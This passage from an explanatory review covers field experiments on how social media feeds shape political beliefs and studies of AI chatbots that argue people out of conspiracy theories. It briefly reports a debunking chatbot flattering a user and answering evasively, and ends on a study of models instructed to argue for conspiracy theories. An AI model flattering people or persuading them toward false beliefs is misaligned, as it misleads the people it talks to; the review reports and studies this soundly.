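because only 1 of the 1,024 equally likely combinations contains nobody who agrees, and 10 contain exactly one person who does. This seems negligible, but everyone gets about 50 chances to leave. As people come and go, some communities become slightly unbalanced by luck. Once one side has fallen to 30% of a community, the same calculation gives its members about a 15% chance of leaving at each meeting, while the chance for the majority is about 0.01%. Departures make the minority smaller still, which drives out more of its members. The communities end up almost completely segregated, though nobody wanted them to be.

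In Törnberg's model, personalization reduced segregation. When people met more members who agreed with them, fewer became dissatisfied and left, so the communities stayed mixed. A filter bubble might therefore keep people in a diverse community they would otherwise leave.

To check the model's main assumption, Törnberg analyzed comments on r/MensRights, a Reddit forum that became more uniform over the years. Among users whose language was closest to the forum's average, 13.5% stopped posting for at least six months, compared with 20.0% of those furthest from it. This fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because unusual language can reflect an interest in different topics and people stop posting for many reasons. The simulated people never change their minds, so the model can explain how like-minded groups form but cannot show that beliefs harden inside them.

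### When opposing views get through

One-sided feeds may not be the whole problem, because seeing opposing views can also harden beliefs. Bail and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of such exposure in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. They surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter regularly, then paid a random group to follow a bot for a month. The bot retweeted politicians, commentators, media outlets and other organizations from the opposing side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative bot became slightly more liberal, but that change was not statistically significant.

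Later researchers have often cited this experiment as a warning that exposure alone does not bring people together. Larooij and Törnberg, for example, relate it to their finding that simulated users kept engaging with their own side when the platform promoted the other side. But the experiment does not show that opposing views usually backfire. In a study reviewed by Hartmann and colleagues, Beam and colleagues found that people who saw news on Facebook, including news that contradicted their views, became less polarized over time. In an experiment Messing describes, Broockman and Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN, a rival channel with a more liberal audience. The viewers generally became less polarized in their views, although the standard measures of affective polarization did not change.

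Hostility might explain some of the difference. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that opposing views can strengthen a belief when people avoid or discredit those who hold them, and insults give people a reason to do both. They cite research by Lin and colleagues in which political discussion across party lines led people to unfriend one another, which increased affective polarization. Incivility made the effect worse. Bail and colleagues did not vary the tone of the posts, so their experiment cannot distinguish the effect of hostility from that of disagreement. To do that, researchers would have to show people polite and insulting versions of the same opposing argument.

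Much of the hostility in a feed also comes from the user's own side. According to Duskin and colleagues, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that Twitter's algorithm did not enclose users in filter bubbles, but did amplify emotional posts that were more likely to disparage the users' political opponents. People with such feeds could see plenty of posts from both parties and still learn about their opponents mainly from people who disparage them.

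## What happens to beliefs when a feed is changed?

Changing someone's feed for a few weeks or months usually doesn't change their political views. The main exceptions come from X, where turning on the ranking algorithm shifted some opinions to the right, and where moving hostile posts up or down in the feed changed how warmly users felt towards the other party.

These findings come from field experiments. Researchers change the real feeds of a randomly chosen group of users and later compare their answers with those of users whose feeds stayed the same. Audits that use automated accounts can't measure these effects because bots have no beliefs.

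### Three changes to Facebook in 2020

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let a team of academics work with its own researchers on experiments. For three months, they changed the feeds of users who had agreed to take part and surveyed those users about politics.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on both platforms. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), their exposure to uncivil content on Facebook fell by almost half, while the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. But they did not differ significantly in issue polarization or affective polarization from users who kept the ranked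 feed.

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports an experiment that removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. These users saw much less political news and clicked on less partisan news. They also ended up knowing less about current events, since reshares spread real news as well as rumors. Iyer reports no significant difference in polarization here either.

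*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the echo chamber theory most directly. Software at Facebook estimated the politics of each user, Page and Group. The researchers moved everything from like-minded sources, political or not, lower in the feeds of a random half of the 23,377 participants. On a typical day, these participants saw 92 posts from like-minded sources, compared with 143 for the control group.

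| Facebook feed | Content from like-minded sources | Content from opposing sources |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranked feed | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Chronological feed | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| Ranked feed without reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% |
| Ranked feed with like-minded sources pushed down | 36.2% | 27.9% |

The first two experiments hardly tested what happens when people see more of the other side, because both changes slightly reduced that exposure. The third increased it, but most of the space freed by removing like-minded posts went to sources with no clear leaning. Participants in the third experiment also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw.

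Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight main outcomes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

### Why might nothing have moved?

The samples were large enough to detect small effects. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out changes of 0.12 SD or more in all eight outcomes, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. They also made 272 comparisons within subgroups, such as people with more extreme views, and none was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

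The changes may have been too small. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw. If that figure applies to the 51 like-minded posts that participants no longer saw each day, only three or four of them were about politics. People also hear about politics from television, friends and family, especially in the last weeks of a presidential campaign.

Participants had also used Facebook before the experiment, often for years. If like-minded posts had already hardened their views, three months with fewer of them might not undo that. However, Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on how long ago someone had joined Facebook, which counts against this explanation. They acknowledge that adding like-minded posts could increase polarization more than removing them reduces it, but they tested only removal, for ethical reasons.

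*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) offers a more specific criticism. During the experiments, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ordinary feed's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud, and it later reversed the changes. The control group in the chronological feed experiment therefore saw unusually little news from untrustworthy sources for part of the time. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to such sources fell by about 24% in this period.

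Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. But Bagchi and colleagues consider this caveat inadequate, because the system changed in the middle of the experiment and the paper did not report the change.

We can roughly estimate how much this matters for misinformation. Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological feed scores 100, the ranked feed scores 59.1. Suppose the emergency changes had lowered that score by 24% for the whole experiment. Without them, it would have been

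59.1 / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 77.8

or about 22% below the chronological feed. Ranking would still have reduced untrustworthy content, but by about half as much. The true correction is probably smaller, because the changes began around early November, almost halfway through the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently.

The effects on polarization are harder to estimate. If Facebook's normal ranking is more polarizing than the emergency version, the experiment understated the benefit of leaving the normal ranking. Nyhan and colleagues had a similar problem because they measured attitudes only after the election, when both groups had the cleaner feed.

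Meta's involvement is another reason for caution. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to evaluate its independence, judged the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text, but they could not stop the company from changing the feed they were studying.

### Two more Meta experiments

In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, another study from the 2020 project, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut by about 70% people's exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation. They found no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had previously seen a lot of it.

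UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), by the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, explains why this result is less reassuring than it sounds. The experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day. A source counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it at least twice, so misleading posts from other sources stayed in the feed. Exposure was also very uneven. The most exposed 2.5% of Facebook users got about 60% of the political and social content they saw from Pages and Groups from untrustworthy sources. Such sources seem most likely to harden the beliefs of these users, but the estimates for heavy consumers are less precise than the average.

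In the other study, *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), researchers removed political ads from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the election and found no detectable effects among 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. The result is less surprising given that most presidential ads targeted the party's own supporters and many asked for money.

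### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The experiments on Meta's platforms removed things from the feeds of people who were already used to ranking. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people start using a ranked feed. The researchers worked without X's cooperation, by paying people to choose one of the two feeds X offered to everyone.

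The participants were 4,965 active US users. Before the experiment, 76% used the ranked "For you" feed and 24% used the chronological "Following" feed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. Some people switched to the ranked feed, some switched to the chronological one, and the rest kept the feed they had. The researchers compared each group of switchers with people who had started on the same feed and kept it.

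| Outcome | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizing issues that matter to Republicans | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considering the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Lacking a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Overall index of policy and news attitudes (higher is more conservative) | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
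| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Following any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects on every outcome in the table except partisanship and affective polarization, while switching it off had no significant effect on any outcome. The effect of switching it on was small for the overall index, at 0.12 SD (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21 SD).

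A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another can differ by chance, so it is worth checking the asymmetry itself. If switching on and switching off had equal and opposite effects, the two estimates for the overall index would add up to about zero. Before rounding, they add up to 0.124 + 0.017 = 0.141 SD. The published interval and *p*-value imply standard errors of about 0.043 and 0.023, which gives

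√(0.043² + 0.023²) ≈ 0.049

for the sum. The sum is nearly three standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry mainly by the accounts people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Political activists wrote about 27% of the posts in the ranked feed and 22% in the chronological one. News outlets wrote 11% of the posts in the ranked feed and 27% in the chronological one. The ranked feed also contained somewhat more conservative content. People who switched to it started following more conservative accounts, especially those of activists.

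Once someone follows an account, its posts appear in the chronological feed too. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had left it off. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same kinds of accounts as before, so they kept the network it had helped them build.

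Audits of Twitter found that a user's network affected the feed far more than ranking did, but part of that network may be a result of earlier ranking. This could also explain the Facebook results, since people who moved to a chronological feed in 2020 kept the friends, Pages and Groups they had collected under the old one.

The explanation is plausible but not proven. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again during the experiment, and the researchers did not randomly assign people accounts to follow. The new follows could be a result of changing opinions as well as a cause. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also older and more educated than the rest, and they used X more for news. The results held when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but the researchers could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control.

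### Hardening, or a shift to the right?

The effect on X was at least partly a shift in direction, since the average opinion moved to the right. Whether beliefs also hardened depends on who moved. In the earlier example of two people at 30 and 70, suppose higher numbers are more conservative. If both people move up equally, the shift is only in direction. If only the person at 70 moves up, by 4 points, the average rises by 2 points, the distance between them grows by 4, and that person's belief becomes more extreme.

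The second case seems closer to what happened. When Gauthier and colleagues split the sample by party, the effects came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the journalism professor Ramón Salaverría describes people who were already conservative or independent becoming more conservative. That shift is hardening for a conservative, but an independent near the midpoint may simply have been persuaded.

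The results on Trump also suggest hardening. Participants could object to the criminal investigations in several ways, for example by calling them an attack on people like themselves. The algorithm had a larger effect on the less common objections, and Gauthier and colleagues infer that it mostly affected more loyal Trump supporters. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because the most loyal supporters are not always the ones who hold rare opinions. The sample was also too small to compare subgroups reliably.

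Participants in the survey gave their policy priorities and their views on Trump and Ukraine only at the end, so we can't tell how far any one person moved. Random assignment makes the difference between the groups credible without a "before" rating, but it doesn't show whether the people who moved started at 50 or at 90. Neither this study nor the Meta experiments included certainty among their main outcomes.

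The rightward direction of the shift reflects X in 2023, when the algorithm favored conservative content and a few of the most engaging types of account, so it also shouldn't be treated as a general property of feeds. Gauthier and colleagues note that earlier studies of YouTube's algorithm found little evidence of filter bubbles. One of those studies, by Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024), used bots, so it can show what YouTube recommends but not what viewers come to believe.

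### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between ranked and chronological feeds changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed only people's exposure to hostile political posts, to test whether such posts make them dislike the other party. *Science* published the study in 2025 under a different title.

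The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024 and saw at least some political content there. Each participant installed a browser extension that intercepted the "For You" feed as it loaded. A language model checked every political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working with the other side. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the researchers changed anything.

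The feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days of the ten-day study. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment (727 participants). In the other (529 participants), it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics. Each experiment had a control group whose feed kept its original order.

The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the rating by 2.11 points (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more lowered it by 2.48 points (0.17 to 4.79). Both effects are statistically significant, but the intervals are wide, so the true effects could be close to zero or nearly twice as large as the estimates. The effects did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. About 74% of participants noticed no effect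 on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Piccardi and colleagues also put short surveys in the feed. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness, and people who saw more reported more of both, with changes of about 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. A survey after the experiment found no significant difference in these emotions, so the effect on them probably faded quickly. In Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, who did not work on the study, says the change in warmth could either fade or build up over time.

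The researchers describe the effects as equivalent to about three years of change in American affective polarization. This comparison gives a sense of the effects' size, but nobody knows whether they lasted a month, whereas the national trend has lasted for decades.

The two experiments had effects of similar size even though one cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the other raised it by only 23%. This fits Nyhan and colleagues' suggestion that adding polarizing content might matter more than removing it. But the estimates are too imprecise to settle the question, and the inserted posts may have been unusually noticeable or hostile.

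The headline in Scientific American goes further than the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, which showed that hostile posts can make people colder towards the other party but did not compare X's algorithm with a feed that lacked one. Gauthier and colleagues made that comparison and found no effect on affective polarization. One possible reason is that X's algorithm added plenty of material besides hostile posts. For example, posts from entertainment accounts made up 52% of the ranked feed and 42% of the chronological one.

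The size of the change may also explain why the chronological feed on Facebook did not reduce affective polarization, although it nearly halved exposure to uncivil content. In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, only about 3% of what the control group saw was uncivil, so halving that would remove one or two posts in every hundred. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly ten in every hundred, and chose them for political hostility, not just rude language.

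### Leaving the platform

Deactivation experiments remove the whole feed, including its network and ranking. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A random 27% of each group received $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The others received $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks, so the experiment compares five weeks off the platform with five weeks of ordinary use.

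Deactivation had little or no effect on polarization. For both platforms, Allcott and colleagues could rule out effects on issue polarization larger than 0.04 SD. Affective polarization fell by about 0.03 SD, which was not significant after they corrected for multiple tests. That change is very small, though if real, it would equal about a year and a half of the long-term rise in the United States, which they put at 0.021 SD a year.

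Leaving Facebook had clearer effects on what people knew. Those who left became worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by 0.098 SD. They may also have become slightly better at recognizing misinformation, by 0.042 SD, but this result was not significant after correction. In a further analysis, they were less likely to believe three false claims, including that millions of people had cast fraudulent ballots. If that finding is right, Facebook was helping to sustain some false beliefs even though it had no measurable effect on polarization.

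People who left Facebook also reported slightly fewer net votes for Trump, but the estimate narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Gauthier and colleagues note that it is in the same direction as their results on X, though a result this uncertain adds little support to them.

An earlier deactivation experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, produced a different result. Allcott and colleagues found that leaving Facebook reduced issue polarization by a statistically significant 0.10 SD. Affective polarization fell by 0.06 SD, which was not statistically significant. They suggest that Facebook mattered less in 2020 because every other source was full of politics during a presidential election. The two experiments also asked about different issues, which could explain some of the difference.

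The X experiment fits the first explanation. It took place in 2023, more than a year before the next presidential election, and it too changed people's opinions on issues. When people hear less about politics elsewhere, a feed supplies a larger share of what they hear. But there have been only a few experiments, and they used different platforms and changed the feed in different ways, so the effect of timing can't be separated from the effects of other differences between them.

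The effect also seems to depend on the kind of attitude. Within weeks, feeds have changed which issues people consider important, how they judge current events, whom they follow and how warmly they feel towards opponents, but they have seldom changed party loyalty. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (University of St. Gallen, 2026) suggests that opinions on current issues shift more easily than political identities, which may take much longer to change than an experiment of several weeks allows. Someone may have been a Republican for 30 years but have first heard about an investigation last month, from an account that the algorithm recommended.

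## Can talking to a chatbot loosen a false belief?

A chatbot instructed to argue against a false belief can loosen it in under ten minutes. In the best-known study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that one conversation reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%.

Conspiracy theories are a hard test because, according to a popular explanation, people believe them to meet psychological needs, such as certainty or control, and will therefore ignore evidence against them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that believers had never seen good enough evidence. Committed believers often know more about their theory than the people who argue with them, and they believe it for many different reasons, so a standard rebuttal doesn't address most of them. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy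 Theories*, for example, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that 60 percent of the claims people made in support of the "Great Replacement" theory came from only one person each. A language model can respond to each person's own reasons.

### One conversation, step by step

The participants were American adults taking a paid online survey. They described a conspiracy theory they found credible, then the evidence that had led them to believe it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed the description into one sentence. Participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). The analysis left out anyone who answered below 50.

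The survey then randomly assigned 60% of participants to a debunking dialogue. The model received the theory, the participant's rating and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them to give up the belief. It also received the participant's written reasons as the opening message, so its first reply could address them. The other 40% talked to the same model about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether they preferred dogs or cats. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. After three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average, participants rated the same sentence again.

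The researchers later put a similar chatbot on a public website called DebunkBot. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) describes presenting it with the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory and citing how close the Wuhan Institute of Virology was to the first outbreak. The chatbot praised Dollman's openness and agreed that it was natural to question such coincidences. When Dollman raised doubts about scientific institutions, it acknowledged that those doubts were important too. Dollman found its long messages evasive and a little patronizing, and got the best answer by asking for the single most damaging piece of evidence against the theory.

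Dollman's choice of topic, the origin of COVID-19, also shows a limit of the design. The software checked whether a belief was a conspiracy theory but did not check whether it was false. The chatbot's instructions therefore called any belief a visitor entered "epistemically fraught", even though the origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute.

### How far did belief fall?

In the first of two main experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, which asked about conspiracy theories less directly, the difference was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7).

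Most people still believed their theory afterwards. In the first experiment, belief fell by 21.4% in the debunking group and 1.0% in the control group. If that difference of 20.4% is worth 16.8 points, the average starting rating was roughly

16.8 / 0.204 ≈ 82

and the debunking group ended at about 65, which is still on the "true" side of the scale. Some people moved much further. In the debunking group, 27.4% ended below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group. These people had changed sides, and a few may have become just as sure that the theory was false. Someone who goes from 90 to 60 has a looser belief, whereas someone who goes from 90 to 10 has exchanged one firm belief for another.

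The effect is large by the standards of this research. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis in which the more successful methods achieved only modest reductions. Costello, Pennycook and Rand cite an earlier one with an average effect of 0.16 SD, compared with 1.15 SD and 0.79 SD in their own experiments. This comparison somewhat overstates the chatbot's advantage. Only believers took part, so their ratings were close together, and 1 SD was only about 15 points in the first experiment. The same fall would be fewer SDs in a sample with a full range of opinions.

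The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. About 14% of people did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had gone back to their original ratings, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

Belief in other conspiracy theories fell too. Participants in the first experiment had also rated 15 well-known theories, such as claims about the moon landing. Average belief in these fell by 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. For theories a participant had believed beforehand, it fell by 9.4 points in the debunking group and 3.3 points in the control group. The drop in the control group shows why these experiments need one, since people who give a high rating once often give a slightly lower one the next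 time, whatever happens in between.

In the second experiment, people who had the debunking dialogue became more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory. If they acted on this, one conversation could change their feeds for a long time, because feeds depend heavily on whom people follow. But the researchers recorded only intentions, and found no significant effect on willingness to join a protest supporting the theory.

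The dialogues also worked on committed believers, though less well. Among people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview, belief fell by 5.8 points more than in the control group, with a wide confidence interval of 0.3 to 11.4. Among the 10% who believed most strongly in conspiracy theories in general, the difference was 9.1 points (2.7 to 15.4). Costello, Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that people who join conspiracy groups or attend their events might be harder to persuade than anyone in the sample.

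### Were the model's claims true?

A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims that the model made in a set of representative conversations and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. This is reassuring, although the claims came from only a handful of the more than a thousand debunking conversations.

About 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's program of experiments in mind control. The dialogue did not significantly reduce their belief, and its effect on them differed significantly from its effect on everyone else. The model may have failed or declined to argue people out of a true belief, despite its instructions. The evidence for this is weak because the group included only about two dozen people.

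### What did the correction change?

In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had reported two problems to the journal. The paper and the analysis code applied the rules for excluding participants differently, and an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset.

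In September 2026 the researchers added corrected data to the paper's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The first experiment now has 748 participants instead of 774, and the second has 1,346. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The number in the abstract has fallen by about 7% from the original 2,190. The new abstract still puts the reduction in belief at about 20% and keeps the claims about two-month persistence, spillover and committed believers. The 16.8 and 12.3 point figures come from the original analysis and may have changed slightly.

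Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes Costello as saying that none of the findings would change. Independent replications are better evidence than an author's assurance, and in the same article Brendan Nyhan, who led the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources, said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College.

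### Would it work on people nobody paid?

One objection is that the participants were paid to sit through the conversation. Only 1.8% dropped out of the first experiment, but someone who meets a debunking chatbot at home isn't paid to stay and can close the window.

DebunkBot had more than 30,000 visitors in its first few months, and Dollman reports that the vast majority left without finishing a conversation. About a third of those who did finish refused to share their data. Of those who finished and shared their data, 61% became less certain of their theory, 17% became more certain and 23% did not change.

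The 17% figure is weak evidence that debunking hardens some people's beliefs, because the website had no control group and some people will give a higher number the second time even after talking about cats and dogs. The site also invited visitors to test their beliefs against an AI and see whether they changed their minds, which may have encouraged some to treat the conversation as a contest. The most common pattern was to choose 100 both before and after, which 9% of people did.

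The visitors were also unlike typical conspiracy believers. Sixty-eight percent leaned towards the Democrats and 11.5% towards the Republicans, and more had a doctorate than had stopped at a high school diploma. Many had probably read about the research in the news. DebunkBot therefore shows that payment is not essential, but it provides little evidence about whether believers will seek out a chatbot that disagrees with them.

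### Does it matter that the debunker is an AI?

People might listen to a chatbot because it seems neutral, or because admitting a mistake to a machine is less embarrassing. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* by telling some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. All 955 actually talked to GPT-4o, which argued against their belief over two rounds.

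The label made no significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points. Boissin and colleagues also included people with other beliefs that experts reject, such as pseudoscientific claims, and these beliefs fell by about 5 points. The study had no neutral conversation for comparison, so some of each fall may have come from rating the belief twice. Of the people told they were talking to an expert, 21% suspected that it was an AI, but leaving them out did not change the result.

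For *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited 554 people in the US and UK who had negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and held a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. Each person either discussed the theory with Claude Sonnet 4 or had a neutral conversation with it. Discussing the theory reduced belief by 7.9 points more than the neutral conversation did among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13.8 points more among people who thought they were talking to a student, journalist or trainee social worker.

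Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of AI, especially on a personal subject like health. Their participants did see the AI as less neutral than the supposed human. But the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. If suspicious people are harder to persuade, removing them only from the group told they were talking to a human would make the human label look more effective than it was.

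Boissin and colleagues credit debunking's effect to the facts and evidence in the messages. *Just the Facts* reports an eight-arm experiment that tests which features of a dialogue matter. Neither study suggests that debunking works because people place special trust in a machine.

### Beliefs tied to identity and politics

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are centuries old and often tied to religion, politics or prejudice, which might make them especially hard to dispel. Rabb and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one. Some talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against the theory, and others talked to it about working from home. The rest read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no arguments against it.

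Belief fell 13.1 points more after the debunking dialogue than after the neutral one, and 9.3 points more than after the bare statement. The researchers cite the second comparison as evidence that people weren't just trying to please them, since the statement also made the researchers' preferred answer obvious but changed people's ratings much less.

Among people who started with an unfavorable view of Jews, the dialogue also raised favorability by 7.3 points compared with the control group. It had no significant effect on favorability in the whole sample, where most people started with a favorable view. Belief fell less among the participants who were most antisemitic or believed most strongly in antisemitic conspiracy theories.

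The effect faded more than in the original experiment. Rabb and colleagues tracked how much of each person's initial change remained and estimate that 49% was still there after about a month. The average rating in the debunking group fell from 82.3 to 67.4 and had risen only to 70.3 by the follow-up, so about 80% of that fall remained. The estimates differ mainly because belief in the control group also declined over the month. By either estimate, one conversation still had some effect after a month, but we shouldn't assume that every debunking dialogue keeps almost all of its effect for two months.

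Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed there had been fraud in the 2020 election. Their dialogues also weakened the belief more than a neutral conversation or a simple statement that it was wrong. Belief fell most among the strongest believers, perhaps partly because their ratings had the most room to fall. Rabb and colleagues found the opposite, and together the two results suggest that there is no simple rule about who is hardest to persuade.

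New conspiracy theories pose another problem, because the model's training data usually predate the event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can reduce belief in such theories before they become entrenched.

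The table gives the main results that use a scale from 0 to 100.

| Study | Beliefs | Model | Compared with | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs*, first experiment | Any conspiracy theory | GPT-4 Turbo | Neutral chat | 16.8 |
| *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs*, second experiment | Any conspiracy theory | GPT-4 Turbo | Neutral chat | 12.3 |
| Boissin and colleagues | Any conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | Rating before the chat | 10 |
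| Boissin and colleagues | Other beliefs that experts reject | GPT-4o | Rating before the chat | 5 |
| Rabb and colleagues | Antisemitic conspiracy theories | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Neutral chat | 13.1 |
| Ballot and colleagues, AI label | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral chat | 7.9 |
| Ballot and colleagues, human label | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral chat | 13.8 |

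Costello, Pennycook and Rand helped write all of these studies except the replication by Ballot and colleagues, which is especially valuable for that reason. It tested a different model on people who had more at stake in the belief, and found an effect that was smaller than in the original study but still substantial.

### A chatbot that only asks questions

Unlike the chatbots in these experiments, the one tested in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* (2024) supplied no arguments. Street epistemology is a way of talking to people about how they arrived at a belief, without trying to refute it. The chatbot asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory, then what reservations they had about it. Other participants reflected on their reasons or their reservations without a chatbot.

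Belief fell significantly in every group, and the differences between the groups were not significant, so talking to the chatbot had no detectable advantage over thinking the matter over alone. The paper also cites an earlier study by Altay and colleagues, in which a chatbot that argued for the safety of genetically modified food did no better than a list of the same arguments.

Everyone in the experiment had rated the theory between 6 and 9 out of 10, so they presumably had some doubts to reflect on. The beliefs of the most conspiracy-minded people did not change significantly, and the researchers warn that reflection might even strengthen them.

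Reflection was about as effective at loosening beliefs unrelated to conspiracies, such as the belief that spicy food is good for the metabolism. This is a drawback if the aim is accuracy, because a method that adds no evidence can make people less sure of true beliefs as easily as false ones.

### Believers who never ask

Unlike a feed, a debunking chatbot reaches only people who start a conversation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand doubt that many entrenched believers will. They suggest that search engines could answer searches about conspiracy theories with tailored summaries, and that AI accounts could reply to people who share such theories on social media. Rabb and colleagues also suggest reaching believers through advertisements and recommendations from people they trust. They worry that believers could see the chatbot as part of the conspiracy, and suggest being open about its instructions.

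Distrust could limit the effect even when people do talk to a chatbot. In the original experiments, belief fell more among people who trusted AI and institutions. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) shows that distrust can itself weaken persuasion. People strongly warned that the model was politically biased found it 0.31 SD less persuasive and were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

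When people check claims for themselves, prior views also affect how they judge the answers. *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate climate claims. People who already accepted the scientific consensus tended to find the claims and ChatGPT's responses more credible, as did younger people and those who knew ChatGPT well. These are correlations, and Wang did not test debunking dialogues. But they suggest that people who doubt the consensus, and so have the most to learn from a chatbot's answers, may be among those least inclined to believe them.

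### What if the chatbot argues for the conspiracy?

If people change their minds because of good arguments, a chatbot might be just as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a model instructed to argue for or against the theory. Separate fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false.

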